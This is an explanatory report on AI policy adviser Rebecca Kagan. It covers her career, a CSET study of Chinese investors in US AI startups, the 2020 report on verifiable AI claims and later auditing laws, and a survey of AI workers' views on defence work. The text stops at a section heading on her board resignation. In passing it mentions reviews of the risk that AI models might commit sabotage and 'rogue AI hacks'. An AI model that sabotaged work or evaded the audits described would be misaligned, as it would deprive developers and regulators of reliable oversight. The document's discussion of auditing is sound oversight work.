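# Rebecca Kagan on AI policy careers, trustworthy AI development and the governance of effective altruism

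## Who is Rebecca Kagan, and what has she worked on?

Rebecca Kagan is an American adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) policy who has worked at a Georgetown University think tank, at charities in the effective altruism movement and at the US Department of Commerce. She is one of many co-authors of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which proposes ways for outsiders to check AI developers' claims. In 2023 she resigned from the board of Effective Ventures US, one of two paired charities that legally housed several effective altruism organisations, after disagreements that followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

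### Effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and CSET

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritize the long-term future of humanity, a position they call longtermism, and some have worked on the risks of advanced AI for that reason.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large funder of AI safety and policy work. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy*, the organization began in late 2011 as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in 2017. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project* notes that it chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, much as effective altruists do.

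The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a Georgetown think tank that studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced its launch on 28 February 2019 for Open Philanthropy, which had granted it $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected government decisions about AI to matter a great deal, and thought national security officials often cared more about technological superiority than about accidents. It also worried that such a centre could lead to premature regulation. Two grants in 2021 added about $47 million.

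### Career

Kagan took a B.A. in politics, philosophy and economics at Brown University. She then joined CSET as an External Affairs Specialist, according to its staff page *Rebecca Kagan*. CSET also lists three research publications under her name. She worked there at some point between the centre's launch in early 2019 and February 2021, when a CSET brief described her as a former member of staff.

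Kagan also ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project with Jade Leung and Ben Clifford. Open Philanthropy funded the project, an incubator for new charities, companies and projects with longtermist aims. It operated from April 2020 through May 2021, according to *Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Ten people went through its ten-week fellowship. Seven groups pitched for seed money at the end, three received offers, and only one took the money and started work. Kagan, who writes on the Forum as rebecca, explained there that two of the offers were small because the funders were unsure what the recipients would do, not because money was short. The incubator closed mainly because it lacked staff. One founder had left for another job, one chose graduate school, and the third did not want to carry on alone.

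Kagan graduated from Harvard Law School in 2024. A J.D. normally takes three years, so she probably started in autumn 2021, and her work for EA charities overlapped with her studies. For part of this period she was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many of its grants to individuals and small projects. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its outgoing chair (Bergal, 2023), lists Kagan among the permanent managers who joined and then left. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, while applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023.

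In a reply to Bergal, Kagan wrote that she had left because the Effective Ventures board took up her time after FTX collapsed. She did not go back because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". She complained that busy part-time managers lean on people they know, so applicants from inside the movement get funded easily and promising outsiders get missed. She wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise, though she added that she had never done the hiring for these roles and could be wrong. EA Funds has since shut the fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund instead, as it announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

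*Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (Cotton-Barratt and rebecca, 2023) named Kagan as one of the three members of the Effective Ventures US board on 30 January 2023. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (Robinson, Ross and Beckstead, 2023) announced her resignation on 17 April.

Her latest known job is senior policy advisor in the Commerce Department's Office of Policy and Strategic Planning. She was listed in that role in a notice for *Under the Hood of AI Policymaking*, an off-the-record talk at Harvard Law School on 28 January 2026. She also held an AI fellowship at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre. The center's undated biography, *Rebecca Kagan*, matches this and lists her as a "Non-Employee Project Fellow". No later dated statement of her position has turned up.

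Kagan is also sometimes described as a former employee of Open Philanthropy, but this is unconfirmed. Neither CSET nor the Berkman Klein Center mentions such a job, and no primary source for it has surfaced. The description may come from her work for a grantee, since Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of CSET and for the incubator.

### The study of foreign investment in US AI startups

Her most substantial piece of research is *From China to San Francisco*, a CSET data brief of February 2021. In it, Kagan, Gelles and Arnold (2021) asked where the investors in leading American AI startups are. This matters for policy because an investor can sometimes use a stake to obtain private technical information or gain control of a company, and the Chinese government has an explicit strategy of investing in foreign AI firms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews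 such deals. Since 2018 it has had power over foreign stakes that fall short of control, but at the time of the brief it had blocked only five investments in thirty years. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, wanted mandatory CFIUS filings for every Chinese or Russian investment in an AI company. Kagan and her co-authors took no side on that proposal, but complained that hardly anyone had counted the investors.

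For their count, they used data retrieved on 16 September 2020 from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and funding rounds. For the main group, they merged four lists of promising AI startups, two from Forbes and two from the data firm CB Insights, and kept the 177 private companies with US headquarters and no more than 5,000 employees. They drew a comparison group of 151 leading startups in other industries from similar lists by LinkedIn, Forbes and AngelList. A third group included all 3,029 US startups that Crunchbase tags as AI companies and that passed the same filters.

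The authors then matched each startup to its funding rounds and investors. They included rounds from the earliest "angel" funding to Series J, and excluded loans, grants, crowdfunding and anything after a stock market listing. They used Crunchbase's location for each investor and counted Hong Kong as China.

| | Top US AI startups | Top US non-AI startups | All US AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups in the group | 177 | 151 | 3,029 |
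| Investors from outside the US | 24% | 18% | 31% |
| Investors from China | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Startups with at least one Chinese investor | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Funding rounds with a Chinese investor | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Money raised in those rounds | $3bn of $21bn (15%) | $5bn of $31bn (15%) | $7bn of $55bn (12%) |

China was thus the most common foreign location for investors, ahead of Japan and the United Kingdom at about 2 percent each. The 50 China-based investors made up a twentieth of all investors but had invested in a fifth of the 177 startups. The most active, Baidu Ventures and Tencent, had each invested in four.

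Kagan and colleagues concluded from these figures that Chinese investors take a disproportionate interest in AI. The evidence is more mixed than their summary suggests. Chinese investors took part in rounds worth 15 percent of the money raised by top AI startups, and the share was the same for top startups in other industries. One endnote describes the gap between 20 and 13 percent as statistically significant, but another reports that only a startup's place in the top tier, and not its focus on AI, affected whether it had a Chinese investor at all. The top AI companies' funding rounds were also not significantly more likely to include a Chinese investor than those of other top companies.

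AI startups did have more Chinese investors per company, a difference that held up in the paper's tests. But a few companies had far more than the rest. Pony.ai had 13 Chinese investors, TuSimple 10 and Kneron 5, and all three had roots or operations in China. They make up 28 of the roughly 68 pairings of a Chinese investor with a top AI startup, based on the published counts. The paper tests the counts with Poisson regression, which in its basic form assumes a fairly even scatter around the average, so outliers this large can make a difference look more certain than it is. The safer reading is that Chinese investors favoured successful American startups in general, and that a handful of AI companies with Chinese ties attracted unusually many of them.

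The data also have limits. Crunchbase had a location for only 919 of the 1,191 investors in the main group, so the percentages leave out almost a quarter of them. Investors were classified by location, so a fund in California that manages Chinese money would count as American. The $3 billion is the full value of every round that a Chinese investor joined, and the Chinese investors' share could be far smaller. The authors warned that their lists of "top" companies might not be representative. The figures stop in September 2020, before the boom in generative AI, so they don't show who funds American AI companies now.

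Kagan and her co-authors also said they could not tell whether profit, strategy or both drove the Chinese investments, and they pointed to CSET research on each side. Their colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang treated technology transfer as an explicit goal of Chinese investment. But CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* found no sign that Chinese investors abroad disproportionately sought out companies relevant to defence, a finding it reported with low to moderate confidence. The brief therefore did not establish that the 20 percent figure measures a security threat.

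In the study's domestic half, 49 percent of the American investors in top AI startups were in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with 40 percent for top startups in other industries, and 95 percent of the top AI startups had at least one Bay Area investor. New York came next with 18 percent of the American investors, less than its share in other industries. In a companion CSET brief, also on Kagan's list of publications, 71 percent of the top AI startups had at least one corporate investor.

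### The newsletter

The Berkman Klein Center credits Kagan with writing a biweekly newsletter on AI and national security while she was at CSET. It does not name the newsletter, but the description fits *policy.ai*, which CSET published every two weeks in its early years. A typical issue, from October 2019, opens with short items on the US blacklisting of Chinese AI companies, Russia's new AI strategy and a Google collection of deepfake videos for training detectors. It then covers new federal grants and a bill on visas for science graduates, followed by a reading list, CSET's translations of foreign documents, job openings and events. The issue has no byline, so nothing in it can safely be treated as Kagan's own opinion. The newsletter is now monthly and written by Friedland.

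### What she wrote alone and what she co-signed

Very little of this public writing is Kagan's alone:

- Kagan (2024), in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, a short EA Forum post of April 2024.
- Her comments on the EA Forum, including the one on the Long-Term Future Fund. In some of the comments from early 2023 she was answering questions for the Effective Ventures boards and not only for herself.

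The rest has co-authors:

- *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with a long list of contributors.
- The three CSET publications: the brief on investors' locations, its companion on corporate investors, and a survey of AI professionals about work for the Defense Department.
- *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* (August 2021), with Leung and Clifford.
- The January 2023 announcement of interim chief executives at Effective Ventures. Cotton-Barratt and rebecca wrote it on behalf of the boards, and cautioned that other members might not share its more subjective judgements.

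## What did the 2020 report on trustworthy AI propose, and what came of it?

By 2020 more than 80 organisations working on AI had published ethical principles. They promised safety, fairness or respect for privacy, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether they kept these promises. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten mechanisms to help outsiders check.

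### Kagan's part in it

Kagan is forty-fifth among the report's 59 authors, with CSET as her affiliation. Three CSET colleagues, Helen Toner, Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, are also listed. Five lead authors contributed equally, and the others appear "roughly in order of contribution", so Kagan's share was probably small.

According to the authorship note, every listed author contributed substantive ideas or work, but this could mean writing, research or review for a single section. The note also states that, except for the lead authors, inclusion "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report". According to an appendix, the number of people involved made it hard to keep every author fully supportive of all the content.

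The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Toner attended, but Kagan is not on the list of participants. Specialists then drafted the sections they knew most about. The text does not identify which part Kagan worked on, so none of the proposals below can be treated as her own view. Her name on the report shows little more than that she took part and was willing to be listed.

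### What makes a claim verifiable

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. "We will act in society's interests" is too vague to test, but an inspector could test "We will follow the data protocols we have published" by comparing the protocols with what the company did.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" borrows a method from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build a safety case out of claims, arguments and evidence. A company might claim that its system protects medical records, offer test results as evidence, and give an argument for why those results support the claim. A critic can then challenge the tests or the reasoning instead of having to decide whether the company seems honest.

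They were also concerned about competition, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to cut corners. Checkable claims could reduce this pressure between companies and perhaps also between countries.

### The ten mechanisms

Four of the mechanisms are institutional. One is third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor sees confidential material, tests the developer's claims against it and can publish a conclusion without revealing trade secrets. According to the report, a government-backed body, several agencies within a government or private experts could conduct the audits, or companies could audit themselves and disclose the results. Nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI, so the report recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

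In a red team exercise, people imitate attackers and look for flaws in a system or organisation. The evidence is a record of what they tried, what worked and what the developer fixed. Bias and safety bounties pay outsiders to report problems. The authors feared that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that a system has few problems.

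When developers share incidents, outsiders have a list of known failures to ask about. Companies tend to keep quiet about their failures because publishing one embarrasses them alone, even though everyone else learns from it. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" suggested that a neutral third party could collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names.

Three more mechanisms concern software. Audit trails are logs of how people designed, trained and operated a system, which investigators can use to trace an accident back to a decision. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, but the report warned that an explanation can satisfy a user and still misdescribe the model, which would create unjustified trust.

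Privacy-preserving machine learning turns some promises about data into technical properties that a specialist can test. Federated learning keeps raw data on users' devices and sends only model updates to a central server. Encrypted computation lets a model work on data that its operator cannot read. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide individual contributions. In the report's survey example, each person flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides the answer. If a share *p* of people would honestly answer yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. A survey with 40 percent yes answers implies a true figure of about 30 percent, but no single yes shows for certain what that person's honest answer would be.

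The last three mechanisms concern hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated environment on a chip that protects data and programs even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. With remote attestation, the machine also signs a cryptographic statement of which software is running, and a distant party can check the signature. In 2020 enclaves existed for ordinary processors but not for the specialised chips that large models need. In one test the report cites, training an image classifier inside an enclave took about 5 percent longer and reduced its accuracy from 92.4 to 90.8 percent.

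High-precision compute measurement means counting in detail the computing power a project uses. The report recommended that at least one laboratory try this on a single project and say whether others could do the same. Finally, it recommended that governments pay for more computing power at universities, so that researchers with no financial stake could test industry's claims.

### Checking a claim about compute

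Suppose a developer announces that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. All the company's numbers here are invented. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so by the developer's account this model would fall below the threshold.

An outsider can estimate the total from the hardware:

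operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. With 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, the total is about 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

A second estimate starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of six is a standard approximation, based on about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. With 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the first answer.

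The match is reassuring only if the inputs are true. The outsider needs the model's design, the token count, the type and number of chips, the dates of the run and the measured utilisation. Some of these should come from records that the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's logs. Even then, the check can fail in several places:

- Utilisation is easy to misstate. At 30 percent the hardware formula gives 3.7 × 10²⁵, and at 50 percent it gives 6.2 × 10²⁵.
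- The format of the numbers matters. Many chips run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If the peak speed above is for 16-bit work and the run in fact used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the total doubles to about 10²⁶, right at California's threshold. Brundage and colleagues noted that a plain count of operations hides such differences.
- The developer may draw the boundary narrowly. It could leave out failed runs, or the earlier training of a model that it used as a starting point.
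- Logs can show that a run took place, but they cannot show that no other run did.

For that last problem, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested comparing a company's computing power with the amount it reports using. If the company owns 50,000 chips and can account for 36,000, an auditor should ask about the other 14,000. Those chips may have been idle, and the company could also have rented others elsewhere without mentioning it.

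Repeating the run would be a stronger test, but it would take about 35 million chip-hours, or roughly $70 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Few universities could pay that, even with the extra public funding the report proposed. An outsider who confirmed the compute figure would learn only how much computation went into the model, which is weak evidence about whether it is safe.

### Limits and objections

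Brundage and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, but that the public mostly cares about the broad ones. They also warned that nobody may check a claim even when it can be checked, and that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to do anything about it, so they thought regulation was also necessary.

Cooperation between developers also carries a legal risk. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts have consistently rejected the defence that an anticompetitive agreement served public safety. The authors thought that joint work on verification could be lawful with the right procedures, but they did not treat good intentions as a legal defence.

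Before the report came out, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose work the report cites, had objected that seeing inside a system does not by itself let people understand or change it. Expert auditors reasonably address the problem of understanding, but the problem of change remains, because an auditor without a regulator's backing can only publish a finding and hope that customers or investors react.

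Another problem, which Krywko raises in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, is that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author as the 2020 report, proposes that audit findings should expire when their assumptions stop holding, that new releases and serious incidents should trigger fresh reviews, and that automated monitoring should cover whatever changes fastest. This would help with outdated results, but it would not provide tests for abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure.

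The hardest objection to answer is that an auditor who depends on a developer for money and access has a reason to be lenient. The 2026 paper itself cites Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to prevent accounting disasters. It recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that people observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditors and developers, and that an official body supervise auditors. These remedies are sensible, but financial auditing has many of them and still struggles with conflicts of interest.

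### Auditing in 2025 and 2026

Miles Brundage, the 2020 report's first author, later left OpenAI and cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. Fortune (2026) covered its launch in January 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make third-party audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best.

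*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared at the same time. Seven of its 48 authors had also signed the 2020 report, but Kagan was not among them. It is much more specific than the task force proposal. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They would look at the whole company, including how it guards its models and makes safety decisions. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, also discussed the shift from auditing models to auditing the organisations that build them.

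The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level requires more access to confidential information and a broader view of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the top two are not yet feasible.

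They surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Assessments were mostly one-off tests of models, with little attention to how companies managed risk. They concluded that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist, though they counted a few early cases at the lowest level. In one, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

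In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). A week later he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

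At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Auditing was once a research question, and the largest developers have now promised to pay for it, but hiring an auditor is a much smaller step than giving one the access that the second assurance level requires.

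### Incident reporting

In 2020, incident sharing was voluntary. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, had begun a public database of AI incidents, which volunteers and contractors filled using public information. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to add their own cases, and thought the experience might inform "any eventual government efforts" to require reporting.

Some laws now require AI developers to report incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. As enacted, it gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious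 injury. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws go further than the 2020 proposal because developers can no longer choose to keep quiet. But they also offer less, because the proposal was meant to let other developers and the public learn from each case, while a report to an agency may stay confidential.

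The laws' coverage also depends on how they define an incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. This is probably because most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside them. The 2020 authors hoped to collect such near misses, since their definition of an incident included behaviour that "could cause harm". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also conclude that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

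No evidence has surfaced that the 2020 report was the source of these rules. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, credited a working group that Newsom had convened. The working group's slogan, "trust but verify", also appears in the 2020 report, but the report quotes it from Ronald Reagan, who made the phrase famous in the 1980s.

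### Compute measurement

Laws now use a rougher measure of compute than the 2020 report proposed. The report recommended that a laboratory account for one project's compute as completely as possible, but opposed making such detailed reports compulsory everywhere. Lawmakers needed a simple threshold to decide which models a rule covers. California chose 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk.

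In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts both methods in the example above, one based on hardware and one on the model's design, and asks developers for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. That tolerance covers the uncertainty about utilisation in the example, but not a doubling caused by using the wrong number format. Developers still make the estimate themselves, so the guidelines standardise the calculation but don't provide an independent check.

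In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues define frontier developers by what their systems can do rather than by compute, because they consider capability more directly related to risk. Auditors would still examine compute. Brundage and colleagues give a training compute figure as an example of a claim to verify, and they include records of how a company allocates its computing power in the confidential material that auditors should see.

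## What do Kagan's research and public record say about working in AI policy?

Kagan reportedly urged EA Forum readers to take up AI policy work, but no such post has been found. The closest thing in her published work is a survey, written with two CSET colleagues, of how AI professionals feel about working on US Defense Department projects. The survey covers technical work rather than policy jobs, but governments need people who understand AI for both, and the answers give some idea of what attracts such people to public work and what puts them off.

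### The survey of AI professionals

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to detect and classify objects in images. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and newspapers began to write about a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. There was little research on how many AI workers objected, so Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed them for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* Both phrases in the title come from respondents.

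The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who listed skills such as machine learning or computer vision and worked at AI companies in the San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Boston, Washington and Los Angeles metropolitan areas. They ran two small focus groups in late 2019, then emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020. They got 160 full or partial responses, a response rate of 4 percent. Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees.

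The main question was whether people felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. Of the 140 who answered it, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. In an unsigned commentary, CSET reported that only 7 percent felt extremely negative. That is about six people, since 90 saw the version of the question that offered that answer.

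### What attracted people and what put them off

Aiken and her co-authors asked about motives in two ways and got somewhat different answers. When respondents described the most convincing reason for such work in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40 percent mentioned research opportunities or funding. When they chose personally compelling benefits from a list, interesting problems came first and access to unique resources second. Just under half chose civic duty, and a similar share chose the chance to influence the department. The wording may explain the difference, because someone can consider patriotism a convincing reason in general but personally care mostly about the work.

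Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that the intellectual challenge and the Pentagon's budget seemed "too good to pass up" for many in the field, but that describes the enthusiasts better than the whole sample. When respondents explained in their own words why they might refuse defense work, 59 percent mentioned harm, including deaths, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The next most common reason was research constraints, such as limits on publishing. Few worried about low prestige or what their colleagues would think.

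The objections also varied with people's attitudes to defence work. Those who felt negative about it mostly disliked what the department might do with the results, while those who felt positive complained more about security clearances and under-resourced projects. Both groups were small, with 34 positive and 17 negative respondents, so 6 percent of the negative group is one person.

Most respondents said they would be more willing to work on a project that brought a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, or that funded only basic research. A growing threat from foreign adversaries would make 40 percent of the positive group more willing, but only 9 percent of the negative group, so an appeal to foreign threats would mostly sway people who already liked the idea. Administrative or non-combat projects would make 25 percent of the positive group and 45 percent of the negative group more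 willing. 67 percent of respondents were not at all familiar with the department's new AI ethics principles, and over half said the principles did not change their willingness.

People who had worked on defence-funded projects were more positive than those who had not. In its commentary, CSET suggested that the department could win over some sceptics by explaining its work better, especially its research on how people and machines can work together. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the survey. Experience may improve people's opinion of defence work, or people who already approve of it may be more likely to take the jobs. Better explanations also wouldn't persuade someone who understands the department's mission and disagrees with it.

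### The experiment

The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Defense Department contract that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it. One description involved the department's back-office operations. The other four involved either predicting extreme weather for disaster relief or augmented reality headsets for soldiers in battle, and each of these projects had a purely American version and a version with a global aim and US allies.

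| Contract | Respondents | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief, US | 21 | 86% |
| Disaster relief, global | 26 | 81% |
| Battlefield headsets, US | 19 | 42% |
| All five contracts | 118 | 64% |

Whether a project was American or global made no significant difference, even though a global benefit was the most popular incentive elsewhere in the survey. Aiken and colleagues attributed this discrepancy to their own wording. The global-benefit option gave humanitarian relief as its example, so people were probably responding to the relief and not to its global reach.

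They also asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract. 36 percent would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Resigning, joining a public protest and speaking out publicly against the bid were the least popular. The Google protest may therefore have been a poor guide to how most AI workers would behave. However, the experiment did not include anything as contentious as an autonomous weapon. A headset that helps a soldier is a fairly mild example of battlefield AI, yet fewer than half of the people who read the American version were willing to work on it.

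### How much the sample can support

With 140 answers, even a perfectly random sample would leave a wide margin of error. The share with positive views could be from about 30 to 46 percent. The 96 percent of people who did not reply are a bigger problem. If people with negative views were half as likely to respond as everyone else, the true negative share would be about 39 percent instead of 24. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 14 percent.

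To test whether the subject was putting people off, Aiken and her co-authors sent some invitations that did not mention defence or security. The response rate hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the pilot mailings went to only about 300 people each, so response rates of 3 or 4 percent meant a dozen replies at most. They described their results as a first step and "not definitive conclusions", which is fair. The survey is good evidence that AI professionals disagreed about defence work, but it can't reliably show how many were on each side.

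The experiment is more reliable because respondents got their scenarios at random, so nonresponse can't explain why those who answered preferred disaster relief to battlefield work. The gap between the two American projects was 44 points, but with about 20 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 17 to 71 points. The direction of the preference is clear, at least among people willing to answer such a survey.

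A larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, came to similar conclusions. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys. In 2021 RAND surveyed software engineers from top computer science universities, Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, and received 1,178 responses. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. RAND's response rate was only 1.1 percent, so the two surveys could share the same bias. CSET also treats its question about willingness as a measure of behaviour, but people who say they would join a project may not actually join it.

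The same comparison dates the CSET survey to 2019 and lists 164 responses and a 1.4 percent response rate. It does not explain why these numbers differ from those in the original report, which is the better source because it describes the mailings in detail.

Nearly all of the 62 people who answered a survey question about responsibility said that national governments should mitigate the harms of new AI technologies, and they ranked governments as more responsible for this than companies. But a minority of respondents trusted the US government to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three-quarters trusted their own employer.

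### The Harvard talk

Kagan spoke about government work more directly on 28 January 2026, in *Under the Hood of AI Policymaking*, the talk at Harvard Law School. The school advertised it as "a great opportunity for students thinking about careers in public service or tech policy". According to the announcement, the talk would cover how officials make AI policy, who the key players are, how agencies coordinate and what it is like to work on these questions from inside government, with examples such as executive orders, export controls and the division of power between federal and state regulators.

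The announcement of the talk shows that she was willing to discuss her job with students who might want a similar one. The talk was off the record, so there is no public account of what she said, including whether she encouraged them to apply or which jobs she thought were worth having.

### The case for AI policy careers from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, makes a case for government work in its guide *Working in US AI policy*, though nothing on record shows that Kagan endorses it. The guide argues that the US government is likely to be a key actor in developing and using advanced AI, that individuals in government can have a large positive impact, and that the government is short of people with AI skills. It concludes that a newcomer with those skills should make more difference there than at a company that already employs hundreds of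 similar people. It also argues that government was already a good career for people who want to do good, so the choice could be worthwhile even if the predictions about AI are wrong.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic illustrates why government staff might matter. The two sides disagreed over military autonomy and the use of AI to analyse commercial data about Americans. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, argued that Congress and the courts should decide which uses are acceptable, and that if Anthropic thought the law was inadequate, it should have explained to Congress what AI can do and pushed for better legislation. That would only work if somebody in Congress understood the explanation, as a technically trained staff member could.

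The nonprofit also advises people to think about career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, reputation and contacts that make later jobs easier to get. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggests asking what a job would teach about how people in Washington think, how policymaking works and the issue itself. It recommends places where newcomers get feedback on their writing, research and management, and it counts an institution's reputation and the chance to publish as credentials. Most entrants will not be close to an important decision straight away, and if only one in twenty ever is, the rest need to gain something else from the job.

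### Objections to the case

Policy work can matter even if governments do not lead the development of AI, because a government can regulate technology it does not make. California's incident reporting rules, for example, apply to private developers. A sceptic could argue that governments are unlikely to lead, since they can buy systems from contractors and support domestic companies instead of building their own. This is a good argument against joining a government to build AI, but a weaker one against policy work.

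But those rules also show that influence is unevenly spread. California and the European Union require reporting, while the AI companies' agreement with the White House to hire auditors is voluntary. Someone who cares about these questions might have had more influence in Sacramento or Brussels than in Washington. 80,000 Hours' guide on where to work is meant to help with this choice, but a single election can raise or lower an office's influence, and newcomers have to choose before they know which will happen.

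80,000 Hours warns in *AI policy in the US government* that earlier ties to one party, including donations, can effectively lock a person into that party for many roles. They can also rule out political appointments while the other party holds the presidency. Someone who stays neutral keeps more options open but may never get a political appointment, and political appointees often have more say over policy than career staff.

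Most federal roles also require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Many think tanks accept non-citizens, and some congressional jobs are open to green card holders, but those jobs are even harder for them to get than for citizens.

People with influence can also do damage. The older 80,000 Hours guide has a section on avoiding harm, and Open Philanthropy feared when it funded CSET that this could lead to premature regulation. A shortage of expertise makes experts more valuable, but it also increases the risk of harm, since an adviser who is the only person in the office who understands AI has nobody to catch their mistakes.

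The shortage may also have causes that more applicants would not fix. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, follows two fictional candidates through the obstacles of Pentagon hiring. One of them, Maya, finished at the top of her data science class, has spent two years building machine learning models and wants to serve her country, but ARI argues that bureaucracy could still drive people like her away. The CSET survey supports this, because the people who liked the idea of defence work were the most likely to object to security clearances. If people like Maya already want these jobs, hiring them faster will help more than persuading more of them to apply.

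## Why did Kagan leave the Effective Ventures board, and was she right to ask for an investigation?

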